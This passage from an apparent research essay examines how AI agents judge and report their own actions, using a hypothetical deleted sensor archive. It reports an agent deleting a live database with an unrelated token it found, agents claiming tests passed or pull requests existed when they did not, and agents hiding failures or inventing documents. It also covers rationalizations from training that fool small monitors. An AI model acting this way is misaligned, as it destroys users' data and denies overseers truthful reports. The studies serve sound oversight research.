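An operator who doubts all three factors does not need to claim that any of them is zero. In the sensor archive example, the operator might argue that the old disk was less reliable than people assumed, that few engineers were interested in fault detection, and that new recordings would have been cheap.

| After the operator's argument about | r | u | g | Expected loss |
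|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.8 | 0.15 | $200,000 | $24,000 |
| The disk | 0.4 | 0.15 | $200,000 | $12,000 |
| The engineers | 0.4 | 0.05 | $200,000 | $4,000 |
| New recordings | 0.4 | 0.05 | $60,000 | $1,200 |

Each change looks modest and might be reasonable on its own, but together they remove 95 per cent of the loss. Three downward revisions are not suspicious in themselves, since three revisions that were each as likely to go up as down would all go down one time in eight. But each revision needs its own evidence. If the operator's only evidence is that some sensors were faulty, it would be double counting to lower g because the data were poor and then lower u by the full amount again because nobody wants to use poor data.

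Multiplying simple averages can also understate the loss. Suppose the recordings were equally likely to be good or bad. If they were good, u was 0.09 and using them would have gained $110,000. If they were bad, u was 0.01 and using them would have gained $10,000. The simple averages are the operator's figures of 0.05 and $60,000. But if the company had used the recordings, they would probably have been good, so the average gain from using them is $100,000. With r = 0.4, the loss is $2,000, two-thirds more than the operator's total.

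Sigmund Freud retold a joke about a man who borrows a copper kettle and returns it with a large hole. The man says that he never borrowed it, that it already had a hole when he got it, and that it was in perfect condition when he gave it back. Any one of these would be a good defence, but they contradict one another.

The three excuses for a closed option can all be true at once. A folder of static on a broken disk may be worthless, unwanted and unreachable, so an operator who makes all three claims may be right. The evidence for them can still conflict. If nobody could open the files last month, the operator can't have listened to the recordings then and found them full of noise.

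Schwitzgebel and Ellis's first test offers a better warning sign, which is that the operator replaces each refuted excuse with another while the estimated loss stays the same. If an investigator shows that the disk was sound, r goes back to 0.8 and the loss should rise from $1,200 to $2,400. If new recordings also prove expensive, g goes back to $200,000 and the loss should rise to $8,000. An operator who gave all three reasons at the start, with a figure for each, and who accepts these increases is probably making a real estimate. An operator who still says "about a thousand dollars", and only now mentions that the sensors were badly placed, probably chose the answer before looking for reasons.

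## How language models judge actions they have already taken

An investigator can ask the agent, as well as the operator, what the deleted sensor archive was worth. Developers already rely on models to judge work the models did themselves. Coding agents often review changes they have just written, and an agent with access to email may have to decide whether its own draft is safe to send.

In several experiments, models judged their own past actions too generously. The experiments tested how models rate program code, answer questions and describe options they did not pick. None had a model destroy something and then judge its value, so they are only indirect evidence of what an agent would say about a lost archive.

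### The same action in a new conversation

In a conversation with a language model, the user and the model take turns writing. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether models judge an action more favorably when it appears in one of their own turns. The paper reports results for ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

In the baseline condition, the user pasted the action into a new conversation and asked the model to rate it. In the "previous turn" condition, the action was in the model's previous turn, and the user then asked the model to rate it. In the "same turn" condition, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply. Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct in the last two conditions than in the baseline.

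In one test, the models wrote patches (small changes to a program) for real software bugs and rated how correct each patch was. Software tests showed which patches worked. Khullar and colleagues used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 0.5. Suppose two working patches get 9 and 7, and two faulty ones get 8 and 3. There are four ways to pair a working patch with a faulty one, and the working patch has the higher rating in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75.

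The ratings put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order in the baseline condition (AUROC 0.99), about 8 in the previous-turn condition (0.92) and about 11 in the same-turn condition (0.89). These figures appear to cover only GPT-5's patches.

The AUROC fell because the model's ratings of its own work rose more for faulty patches than for working ones. Adding two points to every rating would have left their order and the AUROC unchanged. A fixed correction to an agent's estimates would therefore be too small for the worst actions.

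The fall in accuracy also counts against the innocent explanation that a model has more information about a patch it has just written, because more information should have made the ratings more accurate.

Khullar and colleagues also planted fake maintainer comments in the code, with requests for something insecure. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as their own work. In a simulation of office email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

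Telling a model that it had written a patch had little effect on its ratings. When the researchers pasted the same patch into a new conversation and varied only the stated author, a model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point. The bias was also much weaker, and often absent, when the researchers placed another model's patch in the rating model's own turn. The follow-up question therefore does not seem to make ratings more favorable in general.

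Khullar and colleagues also varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the risk of a patch. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

In a side test on the harmfulness of texts that the models had not written, only three of ten models were more lenient on average when a text was presented as their own, and Gemma 3 27B was 2.42 points harsher. The conversations were also short, while a storage agent might work for hours. The researchers excluded cases in which a model refused to accept that it had taken a harmful action, though an agent might well do this when an investigator confronts it with a deletion.

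A simple precaution is to paste the record of the deletion into a new conversation and ask for the estimate there. The new conversation has to include whatever the agent saw at the time. If the agent opened ten recordings and found static, a copy of the model that sees only the folder's name will overestimate the archive's value because it doesn't know about the static.

### Sticking with a visible answer

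*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar bias in answers to factual questions. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then told it about a second model, which they had invented, with a stated accuracy between 50 and 100 per cent. This model's answer matched Gemma's, contradicted it or was left blank. Finally, they let Gemma change its answer, with its first answer visible in half of the conditions and replaced with "xx" in the other half.

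Gemma changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent of the time when it was visible. The gap was larger when the adviser disagreed, with rates of 85.0 per cent (hidden) and 39.2 per cent (visible). When the answer was visible and Gemma received no advice, it never changed it. Psychologists call the human version of this tendency choice-supportive bias.

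Some of the changes of mind when the earlier answer was hidden were random variation, so fewer changes are not necessarily worse. The confidence figures are better evidence of a bias. The researchers measured confidence by the probability a model assigned to each possible answer. Without advice, Gemma's confidence was almost exactly right when its earlier answer was hidden. When that answer was visible, its confidence was 0.21 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, even though seeing the answer gave it no new information about the city.

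This design avoids the problem that Chen and Risen found in Brehm's experiment with household goods. The model answered the same questions in both conditions, and the researchers chose whether to show Gemma its initial answer, so noisy preferences cannot explain the difference between conditions. The researchers could also record Gemma's initial confidence without leaving it any memory of having answered, which nobody can do with people.

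Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma was just copying the answer it was shown. They asked it which of two numbers was even, then showed it either its own first answer or a wrong answer they had substituted. Gemma changed the substituted answer 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent for its own, so it was still using the question.

In another test, Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model, and the bias disappeared. Gemma changed the answer 33.2 per cent of the time when it was visible and 31.3 per cent when it was hidden. This seems to conflict with Khullar and colleagues' finding that stated authorship hardly matters. The two results may be compatible, because Khullar and colleagues tried to create a bias by adding a label in a new conversation, while Kumaran and colleagues removed an existing bias. The tasks also differed,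 and no one seems to have tested both kinds of label on the same task.

Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80 per cent confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to (0.8 × 0.3)/(0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63 per cent. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, its confidence fell on average 2.58 times as much as it should have after disagreement. In this example, its confidence would fall to about 37 per cent and it would switch answers. Its reaction to agreement was almost correct, at 1.1 times the right amount.

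An agent's answers are therefore poor evidence of what the deleted recordings were worth. The agent may defend the deletion when an investigator asks neutrally about the archive's value, and give in too easily when the investigator suggests that the archive must have been valuable.

### Does it matter whether the model had a choice?

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on GPT-4o similar to the human experiments on essay writing. They had the model write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or about an unrelated topic in statistics. They then asked it to rate Putin as a leader, and told it to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge.

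GPT-4o rated Putin more favourably after praising him (d = 2.16 compared with the unrelated essay) and less favourably after criticising him (d = 1.80). These effects are hard to compare with the d = 0.26 that Vaidis and colleagues found for students who were free to refuse, because Cohen's d divides the difference by how much individual results vary, and repeated runs of one model probably vary less than different people do.

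In a second study with 900 runs, the researchers ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay in half of the runs. In the other half, they told it that it could choose freely but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them. The gap between the ratings after praise and after criticism was larger when GPT-4o nominally had a choice (d = 4.18) than when it was ordered (d = 3.23). Another model, Claude 3.5, rated the essays for quality and for how favourable they were, and controlling for these ratings did not noticeably reduce the effect.

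Lehr and colleagues acknowledge a simpler explanation for part of this. A language model predicts how a text will continue, and a text that has just praised someone is likely to stay favourable. They call this a context window effect, after the stretch of text a model can take into account. They argue that this effect cannot explain why the nominal choice mattered. They conclude that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human self, though they do not claim it is conscious.

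Cummins and colleagues disagree in a commentary, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They point out that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can change a model's answers in extreme and unintuitive ways, and that this requires nothing like a self. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr and colleagues (2025) answer that they had described only mimicry of human behaviour. They also present new data that they say refute the context window explanation.

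The result for choice is also odd because GPT-4o was imitating something that people may not do. Vaidis and colleagues found no detectable effect of free choice in 39 laboratories. This makes it more plausible that the wording of the prompt affected the answers in some other way.

If the context window explanation is right, any justification in the conversation for the deletion, even one the operator wrote, could lower the agent's estimate of the archive's value, and an investigator could fix this by removing the justification. If Lehr and colleagues are right, an agent that picked the folder itself should also be more biased than one that deleted it on a direct order.

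### Describing the options it rejected

*Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the evidence closest to the claim that "the archive was worthless". Models picked one of five invented options, each with three good, three bad and three neutral features, and then had to discuss neutral features, such as a "modular architecture". GPT-4o scored how far each description favoured the option, from −5 to +5. An even-handed model's descriptions would all score close to zero.

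| Model | Option it chose | Options it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.30 | −3.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.76 | −2.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.07 | −3.30 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.23 | −0.23 |

Three of the four models described neutral features of the rejected options as clear drawbacks. If an agent did the same with a deleted folder, it would understate g. But the models had only rejected these options, which all still existed.

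Some of the gap may also reflect preferences the model had before it chose, which is Chen and Risen's objection to Brehm. Zhuang and colleagues drew new random features for every trial to prevent this, but a model with a preference against modular architectures will still tend to reject whichever option has one and then describe that feature unfavourably. Researchers could avoid the problem by picking an option at random and telling the model that it had chosen it.

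Zhuang and colleagues then tried to remove the bias with further training. They wrote examples in which a feature gets the same assessment whether it belongs to the chosen option or a rejected one, and others in which the right answer depends on listed facts. After training on 2,500 of these examples, GPT-4o's scores moved to 0.08 for the chosen option and −0.12 for the rejected ones. Across the four models, the bias fell by 94 per cent on average.

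The researchers also tested whether the models could recall which feature belonged to which option. Before training, GPT-4o mini was right about positive features 66 per cent of the time for the option it had chosen and 34 per cent of the time for the others. After training, the figures were 47 and 53 per cent. The gap had almost closed, partly because the model had become less accurate about its own choice.

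Simply asking for step-by-step reasoning nearly removed the bias from DeepSeek-R1's descriptions but quadrupled Qwen3's gap in recalling positive features. Along with the results of Khullar and colleagues, this suggests that operators cannot count on extra reasoning to make a model fairer to the options it gave up.

The training results are promising but preliminary. Each model had only 50 trials, GPT-4o was both a subject and the scorer, and the test resembled the training examples. Nobody has shown that a model with this training would judge the results of a long task more fairly.

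### How training produces justifications

These biases appeared in models that nobody had deliberately biased. Training can also create a bias. Howe and Carroll rewarded Llama 3 8B for habits that later instructions forbade, and the model increasingly explained the instructions away in its reasoning.

In each round, the model wrote 16 replies to every prompt. The researchers kept the replies with the highest and lowest scores and trained the model towards the first and away from the second. For choices between an immediate and a delayed payoff, for example, the score depended only on which option the model recommended and whether it used the right format. Slanted arguments appeared when the model had to reconcile its new habit with instructions to do the opposite, although the training never rewarded such arguments directly.

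Some of the arguments were absurd. One model's reasoning was that writing a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry, raising awareness and so helping to fight racism.

Howe and Carroll then tested whether such reasoning could mislead a monitor, a second model that checks the first one's output. They asked the original Llama 3 8B twice whether each answer followed the written instructions, once with the reasoning and once without. As training went on, in more and more cases the monitor caught a violation from the answer alone but approved the same answer when it also read the reasoning.

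A larger monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, did much better. The reasoning misled it in at most 2 of about 60 cases, however long the training had lasted. But companies often use small monitors because they are fast and cheap. Having the small monitor pass uncertain cases to a larger one may not solve the problem, because it won't pass on a case if the reasoning has led it to a confident but wrong judgment.

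The double check suggests a remedy that Howe and Carroll did not test. A company could run the small monitor with and without the reasoning, and send the case to a larger model or a person whenever the reasoning changes the monitor's answer from "no" to "yes". Sometimes that change will be justified, for example when the agent explains that it checked for a duplicate before deleting a folder, so the reviewer would also need to check that the duplicate exists.

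It is unclear how often this happens in commercial models. Howe and Carroll doubt that a leading company would train a model entirely on data that conflict with its later instructions. They leave open what would happen if only some of the data, say 5 per cent, conflicted with them.

### An honest record of slanted reasoning

An explanation can be faithful and still record motivated reasoning. The storage agent's account of the deletion could be slanted, unfaithful, both or neither:

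| | The agent weighed both sides | The agent looked only for reasons to delete |
|---|---|---|
| The text names what led to the deletion | It sampled the recordings, found mostly static, and wrote this down | It searched for signs of age and disuse, and wrote down each one it found |
| The text omits what led to the deletion | It found a newer copy and relied on that, but mentioned only the folder's age | It picked the largest folder to finish quickly, then wrote that the recordings were noisy |

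The agent in the top right cell would pass a test of faithfulness, because its text accurately records how it reached the decision. To find the slant, an investigator has to look at what the agent never considered. If the text covers the folder's size, its age and the date it was last opened, but no possible use of machine recordings, it is one-sided even though every statement in it is true.

Some researchers use the terms differently. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) uses "motivated reasoning" for cases in which a model adopts an answer because of a hint and then argues for it without mentioning the hint. These cases belong in the bottom row because the text leaves out what caused the answer.

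### Predicting a rationalization before the model writes it

Mirtaheri and Belkin first asked a model a multiple-choice question with no hint. They then asked it again with a hint towards each of the possible answers in turn, and compared the results. Suppose the model answers A without a hint:

- If it switches to B after a hint towards B, the response is "motivated".
- If it still answers A after a hint towards B, the response is "resistant".
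- If it answers A after a hint towards A, the response is "aligned".

Someone who sees only the conversation with the hint cannot tell a motivated response from an aligned one, because the model agrees with the hint in both. The model's answer without the hint shows which it was. In their second test, Schwitzgebel and Ellis similarly ask whether the reasons would have seemed good enough to someone who did not already prefer the conclusion. With a person this is usually a thought experiment, but a researcher can ask a model the question again without the hint.

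The researchers used three small models and four sets of questions, on topics such as algebra, science and common sense. Some hints gave an expert's opinion, and others were a label in the question's formatting. The most effective kind placed the answer in the model's own earlier turn, which fits the findings of Khullar and Kumaran and their colleagues. But that version also asked the model to explain its reasoning, which may by itself have encouraged it to defend the answer.

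Mirtaheri and Belkin then tried to predict motivated responses from the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text and passes to the next. They used a probe, a small separate program that learns to predict something from these numbers. They recorded the activations after the model had read the question and the hint but before it wrote anything, and labelled each recording with the kind of response that followed. They then trained the probe on some questions and tested it on others. The probe learns in rounds, and in each round it gives more weight to the patterns in the activations that most affected its last predictions.

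The researchers removed cases in which the reasoning mentioned the hint. In the remaining cases, the probe distinguished motivated responses from all others before the model had written anything, with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.82. On the narrower task of telling motivated from aligned responses, it did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small model that could read the full reasoning. A probe that used activations from the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano.

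There is some evidence that a model can be disposed towards an answer before it writes the argument for it. In one example, a probe identified the answer favoured by a hint 99 per cent of the time at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell close to chance (25 per cent) in the middle and rose to 95 per cent near the end. The hint seems to have become important again as the model settled on its answer, although the model never mentioned it in its reasoning.

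The probe is not accurate enough to establish that an individual agent's response was motivated. Suppose it flags 70 per cent of motivated responses and 30 per cent of the rest, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.77. If 100 of 1,000 responses are motivated, it flags 70 of those and 270 others, so only about one flag in five is correct. It could still help a company decide which explanations to examine first.

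A probe also requires access to the model's activations. The developer and anyone who runs a model with published weights have this access, but an operator who rents a model over the internet usually does not. Mirtaheri and Belkin tested only multiple-choice questions with explicit hints, and they do not know whether the patterns their probe relies on cause the motivated reasoning or merely accompany it.

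### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have asked a model to value an option the model itself had destroyed. Two papers from 2026 come fairly close. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* has people watch two agents try to repair some harm and judge which did better, on criteria such as speed and preventing the harm from recurring. This measures the quality of the repair, not how much value the agents think was lost.

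*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) applies Arrow and Fisher's reasoning to whether an agent should keep a way to retrieve its sources. Doing so is worthwhile if the expected benefit of retrieving them, when a later need justifies it, outweighs the burden of keeping them retrievable. In the proposed test, the agent receives a new objective after it has decided what to store, then decides whether to retrieve the source. Retrieval is still possible in this test, but introducing a new objective late would also be a good way to find out how much a deleted folder had been worth.

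An experiment on destroyed options could work as follows:

1. Researchers build 200 simulated companies, each with a folder that an agent is likely to delete when it clears storage. They work out the true r, u and g by running many possible later tasks with and without the folder.
2. Just before the deletion, they ask a copy of the agent to estimate the three factors. They then discard the copy, so the agent has no memory of an earlier figure.
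3. The agent issues the command to delete. Only then does the software report, at random, either that the folder is gone for good or that it can still be restored.
4. The researchers ask what r, u and g were just before the deletion, and what the folder could have been used for. They ask half of the time in the same conversation and half of the time in a new one, with the record pasted in as another agent's work.

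The random report in step 3 deals with Chen and Risen's objection. The agent will probably delete folders it already considers unimportant, but those folders will be equally common among the permanent and the reversible deletions. Models keep no memory between runs, so each folder can also be tested in all four versions. A study with two separate groups would need about 100 people in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.40, the average in the human studies, so 200 folders should be plenty.

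If estimates in the same conversation are lower whether or not the folder can be restored, self-attribution bias extends to lost options. If they are lower only after a permanent deletion, the agent resembles Gilbert and Ebert's students, who liked what they had more once they could no longer exchange it. If estimates in the new conversation show the same drop after a permanent deletion, the model values lost things less no matter who lost them, and asking a fresh copy would not help. The lists of possible uses would show whether agents also overlook more unnamed options after closing them.

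A lower estimate can be more accurate. If a folder was worth $24,000, and the agent says $25,000 while a fresh copy says $40,000, the agent is closer. Researchers would have to compare every estimate with the true value, and check whether the agent still ranks valuable folders above worthless ones, as Khullar and colleagues did with patches.

A further version could test the disagreement between Lehr and Cummins. The researchers would order half of the agents to delete a named folder. They would tell the other half that they could choose between two similar folders, but that deleting the named one would be more helpful. The researchers would then have to compare all the agents given a choice with all the agents given an order, because some would choose the other folder and leaving them out would bring back the sorting problem.

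## What agents say they did, compared with the record

An investigator can ask the agent why the sensor archive disappeared, then check much of its self-report against the action log, which the agent does not write.

A language model writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on the text before it. The storage agent wrote its delete command this way, and if someone asks the next day why it deleted the folder, it will write its answer the same way, in a new computation. It has no stored list of reasons to look up, so it may give whatever explanation best fits the conversation.

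The answer can still be well informed, because the conversation usually contains the agent's commands, their results and some of its reasoning. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, point out that a model asked about its own output can also draw on the internal states behind it, including reasoning it never wrote down. But the model can do this only while the original text is in its context. In long tasks, the surrounding software often replaces older messages with a summary to save space, leaving the agent with only the summary.

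Researchers first studied whether models explain themselves accurately by looking at single answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted cues that swayed a model's answers and found that its explanations could leave out the cues. Researchers can compare an agent's account with its behavior more directly, because software records each of its actions.

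### How much the summaries leave out

A coding agent usually ends a task with a message about what it did, and developers often rely on this message instead of reading the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares these messages with the logs in a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used agents on their own projects. Eighty-three per cent of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

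On average, the final message referred to 9.4 per cent of the agent's actions. This figure is low partly because the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. A claim like "I updated the test files" would count as covering one action even if the agent had edited ten files. The median session had 59 actions and the median message made four claims, which could cover no more than 7 per cent of those actions, however honest the agent was.

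The researchers also gave each message to a model that had not seen the log and asked it to list the types of action the message implied. They scored the lists with F1, which measures from 0 to 1 how correct and complete a list is. The median score was 0.14. Length explains much of this low score too, since a list with no errors would score only 0.13 if it included four of 59 items.

The messages were only slightly less complete when something had gone wrong. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the share of actions left out was 1.6 percentage points higher. An investigator therefore can't tell much from an agent's summary being short.

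A more serious problem is an agent reporting an action it did not take. In one session the agent wrote that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the test files, not run them. In another it claimed to have created a pull request (a proposed change to shared code), but the log contained no command to create one.

The study does not establish how often agents' claims lack support in the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used simple matching rules to check claims against the log, had a model judge the claims the rules could not classify, and then checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand. The model found support for 67 per cent of these 99 claims, and the human coder for only 36 per cent. They agreed on 55, when about 45 agreements would be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.185, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers report that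 the model found 35.3 per cent of all claims unsupported, but they draw no conclusion from the figure. The human coder's results cannot replace it, because the 99 claims came only from those the rules could not classify.

The study also covers few irreversible actions. Only 1,148 of the 355,942 actions, or 0.3 per cent, matched the researchers' patterns for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. Some of those deletions may have removed only temporary files. The study doesn't report separately how often agents mentioned these commands, which would be useful to measure next. An agent can leave out 50 routine file reads, but it should mention a single deletion.

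### Summaries that drift back to the plan

Agents often write a plan before they start. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether the final message resembles this plan more than it resembles what the agent did. They sorted the steps in the plan, the log and the message into six types, including READ, WRITE and EXECUTE, and calculated a "repair index":

Rep = LCS(R, P)/|R| − LCS(R, L)/|R|

R is the sequence of steps in the message, |R| is the number of steps in it, P is the plan and L is the log. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, meaning the largest number of steps that appear in the same order in both sequences, with gaps allowed. The index runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the message fits the plan better than it fits the log.

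Suppose the storage agent plans to inspect the sensor folder (READ), save a copy elsewhere (WRITE) and run the delete command (EXECUTE), but skips the copy. If it reports only the inspection and the deletion, both steps appear in the plan and in the log, so the index is 2/2 − 2/2 = 0. If it also reports the copy, all three steps appear in the plan but only two appear in the log, so the index is 3/3 − 2/3 = 0.33.

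Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median index was zero, so agents did not generally change their accounts of their work to match the plan. But the index rose by 0.77 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 0.90) as departure from the plan went from 0 to 1. Departure is 1 − LCS(P, L)/|P|, which is 0 if the agent carried out every planned step in order and 1 if it carried out none.

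Part of this slope could arise because the researchers labelled plans and messages by their wording, but logs by tool names and commands. Suppose an agent plans to edit a settings file, does so with a shell command that the software labels EXECUTE, and truthfully reports the edit. The plan and the message would both contain WRITE and the log would not, so this faithful session would score 1 for departure and 1 for repair. Mistakes like this would raise both measures. Controlling for the lengths of the three sequences left the slope at 0.73, but would not remove this problem.

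If the drift is real, it matters most when the step the agent abandoned was a safeguard. A manufacturer that believes a copy of the archive exists will not look for the original while a laboratory can still recover it.

### Agents that hide a failure

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents admit that they could not do what a user asked. They gave 11 models 200 tasks in areas such as medicine, law and economics, and sabotaged each task. They define "upward deception", a name that comes from research on employees who hide bad news from their bosses, as a final report that would make the user think a task had succeeded although the agent's actions show that it failed. The definition does not require an intention to deceive.

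| What the researchers did | What they counted | Average of 11 models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled the tool for reading the file | Did not report the failure | 62.5% | 27.5% to 97.5% |
| Supplied a file without the needed information | Did not report the problem | 76.4% | 55% to 90% |
| Made the file unreadable and left a similar one beside it | Used the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5% to 90% |
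| Gave no tool for downloading a document | Did not report the failure | 72.0% | 30% to 97.5% |
| | Made up the document and saved it | 22.3% | 5% to 42.5% |
| Asked for a document that does not exist | Did not report the failure | 60.7% | 0% to 82.5% |
| | Made up the document and saved it | 45.0% | 0% to 70% |

The researchers were lenient about made-up documents. They counted an agent as honest if either its answer or the document hinted that the content was invented. GPT-5 often made up documents but labelled them as synthetic, which is why it scored zero on the last task.

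Agents left some problems unreported partly because of their instructions. Many of the tasks with unreadable or unhelpful files required an answer in a fixed format, such as one letter from a list, which left little room for an explanation. When the researchers removed this requirement, the rate of unreported problems fell from 87.5 to 52.5 per cent for GLM-4.5, one of three models they tested again. Telling the three models not to guess and to report anything unusual also lowered the rate, but they still failed to report between 25 and 50 per cent of problems.

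These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more honest. GPT-5 also judged all the answers, including its own. The agents tested had failed to obtain something, whereas the storage agent would have to admit destroying something. The finding about formats is probably the most useful one for an operator. If an agent's closing report is a form with boxes for "task completed" and "space freed", the operator should add a box for problems.

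### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS and then admitted it at length. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates it to 24 April.

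The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a test version of the system, when a login credential did not match. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, or block of storage, at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* reports that the agent looked for an access token to do this and found one in an unrelated file. Someone had created the token to manage web addresses, and Crane did not know that it also allowed deletions. The volume held live data, and Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system did not require confirmation.

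Rental companies lost access to their bookings, and some could not find records for customers who had arrived to collect cars. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that the latest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the rest of the data.

Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had the data restored within 30 minutes of contacting Crane that Sunday. Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site. The old interface the agent had used made these backups look unavailable, so people had assumed they were lost.

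Accounts differ on whether all the data was recovered. Abdelwahab, an engineer at Railway, wrote that the customer was running again with all its data, and Tom's Hardware (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* still mentions a three-month gap, which may come from Crane's first post, written before the recovery. Railway has an interest in claiming a full recovery, but Crane, who had publicly criticised the company, also confirmed that it had recovered the data.

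In the loss estimate, the recovery brings r_after close to r, so little of the loss comes from the data themselves. The rest comes from the harm of going more than a day without them.

### What the confession proves

Before the recovery, Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed instead of checking, and added, "I violated every principle I was given". News reports called this a confession. An investigator would do better to check each claim separately.

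| What the agent wrote | What could confirm it |
|---|---|
| Nobody had asked it to delete anything | The instructions in the conversation |
| It had not read Railway's documentation | The absence of those pages from the action log |
| It had broken its rules | The text of the rules |
| It had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test system | Reasoning the agent wrote before the deletion, if the software saved it |

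The first three claims describe what happened, and people could establish them without the agent's help. The claim about the rules needs some interpretation. The agent quoted a rule that banned destructive commands in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume at Railway is not a Git command, so the agent did not literally break the rule. It reasoned that the deletion was "far worse than a force push", which is one of the Git commands listed in the rule. This is a sensible reading of the rule's purpose.

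Only the last claim is about the cause, and it is the hardest to check. A guess about the test system fits the events, but so do other explanations. For example, the agent may never have considered what the volume contained. Anyone who read the log and the rules could have written a similar confession. To find out how much the agent's version adds, a researcher could give the same log to a different model, tell it that it had done these things, and compare the two confessions.

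The question may also have influenced the agent's answer, because someone who asks an agent why it deleted a database during an outage plainly thinks it did wrong. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma overreacted to disagreement, and an agent might accept too much blame in the same way. To measure this, researchers could ask agents the same question about deletions that a user had properly authorised. As an invented example, suppose an agent confesses to a violation 95 per cent of the time when it committed one and 60 per cent of the time when it did not. If an investigator initially thought a violation was 50 per cent likely, a confession should raise that estimate to only about 61 per cent. Nobody appears to have published real rates.

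Even a sincere and accurate confession can mislead by dwelling on the agent's own faults. The passages that Crane published do not mention that the token had far more authority than it needed, or that the old interface deleted things immediately, while Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion. A company that relied on the confession might write a stricter rule. Railway instead made every deletion reversible for 48 hours, which will protect customers regardless of how their agents reason.

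The agent was also wrong about the consequences. It called deleting a volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible", but Railway reversed this deletion. The Replit agent had made a similar mistake when it said a rollback was impossible. Agents may judge r_after poorly when they are apologising.

### An admission nobody asked for

TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that a developer said on Reddit in September 2026 that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer later deleted the post, and nobody seems to have confirmed the story independently.

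TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that the developer had asked the agent to repair software for analysing stock options by working on copies and leaving the originals alone. The test copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to a location elsewhere on the computer, in this case the developer's live files. When the agent cleaned up the test copy, it followed the junctions and deleted the originals. It then wrote to the developer, "stop and read this. I broke something."

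The agent seems to have written this without being asked, so an accusing question can't have prompted it. It was also immediately useful, because a developer who learns of the deletion at once can stop using the disk before new data overwrite the deleted files. Some Reddit users suggested recovery software and Windows' own stored copies.

The damage included the project's Git history. Git could still list thousands of filenames but could no longer restore the files' contents. Such a list helps someone estimate the loss because it makes what is gone harder to overlook. The message was only a warning, and the developer still had to work out what the files had been used for.

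These two cases don't show that agents usually own up, because a disaster that an agent announces makes a good news story and a deletion that it hides may never be noticed.

### When explanations predict behaviour

Self-explanations contain some information about why a model acts as it does. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. They wanted an alternative to tests with planted cues, which are becoming less informative because the cues influence newer models less.

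They gave 18 models short descriptions and a yes-or-no question, for example whether a patient has heart disease. The model answered and explained its answer. The researchers then picked a similar real case that differed in at most two respects, such as the patient's age and cholesterol. Five other models predicted how the first model would answer the new case, once without seeing its explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues calculated

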